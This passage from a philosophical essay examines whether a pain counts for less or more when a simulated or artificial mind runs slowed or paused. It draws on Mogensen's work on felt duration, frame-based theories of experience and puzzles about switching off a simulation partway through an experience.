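| Uniformly slowed artificial brain | 1 second | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Computer that ticks every five weeks | 1 second | 1,000 years | 10 microseconds |

The last row uses the same hardware as before, which needs 10,000 ticks per simulated second. The computer is active for only 10 microseconds per simulated second, even at S = 1. Excluding idle periods therefore has the awkward result that the simulated person's pains would always count 100,000 times less than ours, however vividly the person described them.

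### What is felt duration?

Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that we should be less confident that felt duration is what matters. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes throughout that the pain lasts five is no better off for the mistake. So if felt duration matters, it must be part of the experience itself, and it's hard to say which part. He considers two theories he finds plausible and argues that neither makes felt duration important in its own right.

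According to the cognitivist theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Mogensen thinks that the speed of our thoughts relative to outside events doesn't in itself make a pain better or worse.

The slowed simulation supports his view. In the simulated garden, thoughts and events slow by the same factor, so the pain in the toe seems to last a normal length of time. If the person instead sees our world through a camera, time may seem to fly. But the toe hurts as much as before, and it's hard to believe that the camera has made the pain less bad.

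On the other theory, experience is a series of frames, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested something like this in 1864, and the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has developed a modern version. A slowed brain goes through the same number of frames per felt second as a normal one, so by this measure its pain would be exactly as bad.

Mogensen objects that some minds might have continuous experience with no frames at all. If we said that such a mind had a single experience for as long as it stayed conscious, eight hours of its pain would be no worse than one second. He can see why more frames might be worse if there are unconscious gaps between them, because packing in more frames would fill more of the time with pain. But that is a reason to care about clock time. It also limits how much worse the pain could get. If each frame lasts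 *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing every gap multiplies the time spent in pain by

1 + *y*/*x*

With frames and gaps of 50 milliseconds each, the time in pain could at most double.

In this model, slowing a mind uniformly stretches the frames too, so a 50-millisecond frame of pain becomes 50 years of pain. Adding pauses between the frames instead leaves the total time in pain unchanged. Another commenter on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* asks what would happen if the frames were instantaneous. Their total length would be zero, yet the pain surely counts for something, so we would have to count the frames, and their number would be the same at any speed.

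Jason Schukraft, a researcher who has written about animals' experience of time, compares duration with intensity. An electric shock matters because of how much it hurts, not how strong the current is, so perhaps felt duration matters and objective duration doesn't. In the summary, Mogensen replies that this confuses the duration of a stimulus with the duration of a sensation. If you touch a hot stove, the length of the burning feeling matters rather than the length of contact, but we can still measure the feeling by the clock. This is a good reply, although it doesn't show that the clock is the right measure.

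Schukraft estimated a 70 per cent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way. Mogensen prefers a figure between 10 and 30 per cent because he doubts that such differences matter morally, though he adds that his view isn't very stable. He also gives no positive argument that clock time is what matters. In the 2023 version of the paper, he considers it possible that neither clock time nor subjective duration is fundamentally important, and that longer pains are usually worse because of some deeper property.

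### The same life at two speeds

For many people, the best reason to care about felt duration comes from a case much like the slowed simulation. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record all of a woman named Simone's neural activity throughout her life. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her life at various speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If each run gives its subject the same experiences, it seems each life must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

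One argument for this is that the lives are indistinguishable from the inside. For every moment in the fast run, there is a matching moment in the slow one, and the person can't tell them apart. Mogensen replies that this sort of matching isn't enough. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and another that feels exactly the same pain for two. We can match the moment *t* in the shorter pain with

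*f*(*t*) = 2*t*

in the longer one, and no pair of matched moments will feel different. But the two-second pain is surely worse.

The example refutes the general principle, but it doesn't show that slowing makes a pain worse. If both minds run at normal speed, the second mind's neurons go through about twice as many cycles of activity, so about twice as much happens during its pain. If the second mind is instead the first one slowed by a factor of two, it's much less obvious that its pain is worse. Simone's lives are like the slowed case, because every run includes the same events.

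The argument from computational equivalence holds that a simulation performs the same computation at any speed, because a Turing machine is defined by its steps and not by how long they take. If the mind is a computation of this kind, elapsed time should make no difference to how much pain a life contains. Mogensen answers that experience unfolds in time, so a model that leaves time out must be incomplete and can't show that time is irrelevant to the mind. Defenders of computational theories already add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each step.

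However, the argument doesn't depend on computers. If two identical brains went through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other, it seems that any plausible theory should give the two histories equal worth, whether or not it treats the mind as a computation. Someone who shares Mogensen's view could reply that this again ignores time, since one history lasts longer. That is true, but they would need to explain why the extra time is bad for the slower person, who has no additional thoughts, sensations or wishes for the pain to end.

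The reply suggests that a longer pain may normally be worse because more happens in it, though it doesn't prove that duration is irrelevant. We would then measure how bad a pain is by the amount of painful activity a mind goes through, which increases when an ordinary headache lasts another hour but not when the same headache runs more slowly.

Mogensen warns that there may be no natural unit for comparing the amount of thought in very different minds, and we would face the same problem here if we compared a person with a fly. We don't face it with a brain and its slowed copy, because every event in one has a counterpart in the other. On this measure, the stubbed toe in the garden is about as bad as a stubbed toe anywhere else.

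Even if the pain is equally bad at any speed, slowing or pausing someone could harm them in other ways. A person who resumes after a thousand-year pause may find that everyone they knew outside the simulation is dead.

### Stopping partway through a moment

Suppose the shortest possible experience takes 100 milliseconds in a living brain and 100 years in the slowed simulation. If the operator switches the machine off for good after 60 years, has part of an experience occurred, or none?

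If experiences are momentary, as in the cinematic and retentional models, the person was conscious until the end. The question is harder for anyone who thinks a basic experience has a minimum length. Builes and Impagnatiello imagine you and a perfect duplicate in identical rooms, each looking at a red wall. Just after noon, a bomb destroys your duplicate's room. They think it's clear that your duplicate was conscious at noon, because everything in the two rooms was the same until then. If being conscious at noon required an experience that continued past noon, only you would have been conscious. On that view, if a random quantum event determined whether the bomb went off, there would be a 50 per cent chance at noon that your duplicate was conscious at that moment.

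A defender of minimum lengths could say that experiences overlap. An earlier experience that finished at noon would then make the duplicate conscious at noon, even though the bomb cut off a later one. But Builes and Impagnatiello argue that this reply leads to an infinite regress. If a finished experience of at least 100 milliseconds made you conscious at noon, you were already conscious 100 milliseconds earlier. The same reasoning applies to that moment and every earlier one, so you would always have been conscious. They conclude that basic experiences have no minimum length.

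The other option is to accept that whether someone is conscious now can depend entirely on what happens next. In a living brain, it would depend only on the next fraction of a second, but in the simulation, whether the person is in pain in year 60 would depend on what the operator does over the next 40 years. Most people will find this harder to accept, although slowing the simulation only changes how far into the future the dependence extends.

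Some experiences may still occur only once a process finishes. In the experiments with moving lines, people seemed to become aware of the combined result only at the end of a window of up to 450 milliseconds. If the simulation stopped 300 years into such a window, the person might never see the lines that their brain had begun to process. But they could still have been conscious during those 300 years. Mogensen suggests that consciousness might work like a modern screen, which keeps showing one image until the next is ready, so the person could have gone on seeing whatever came before.

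The good an operator can do by switching off the machine depends on which of these accounts is right. If a pain exists only once its window closes, the operator could prevent it entirely by stopping the machine in the window's last year. If the pain is there from the beginning, stopping the machine would only cut it short. And if an unfinished pain becomes real only when the rest of it happens, the operator can't be sure that stopping the machine has prevented anything, because someone could restart it a thousand years later.
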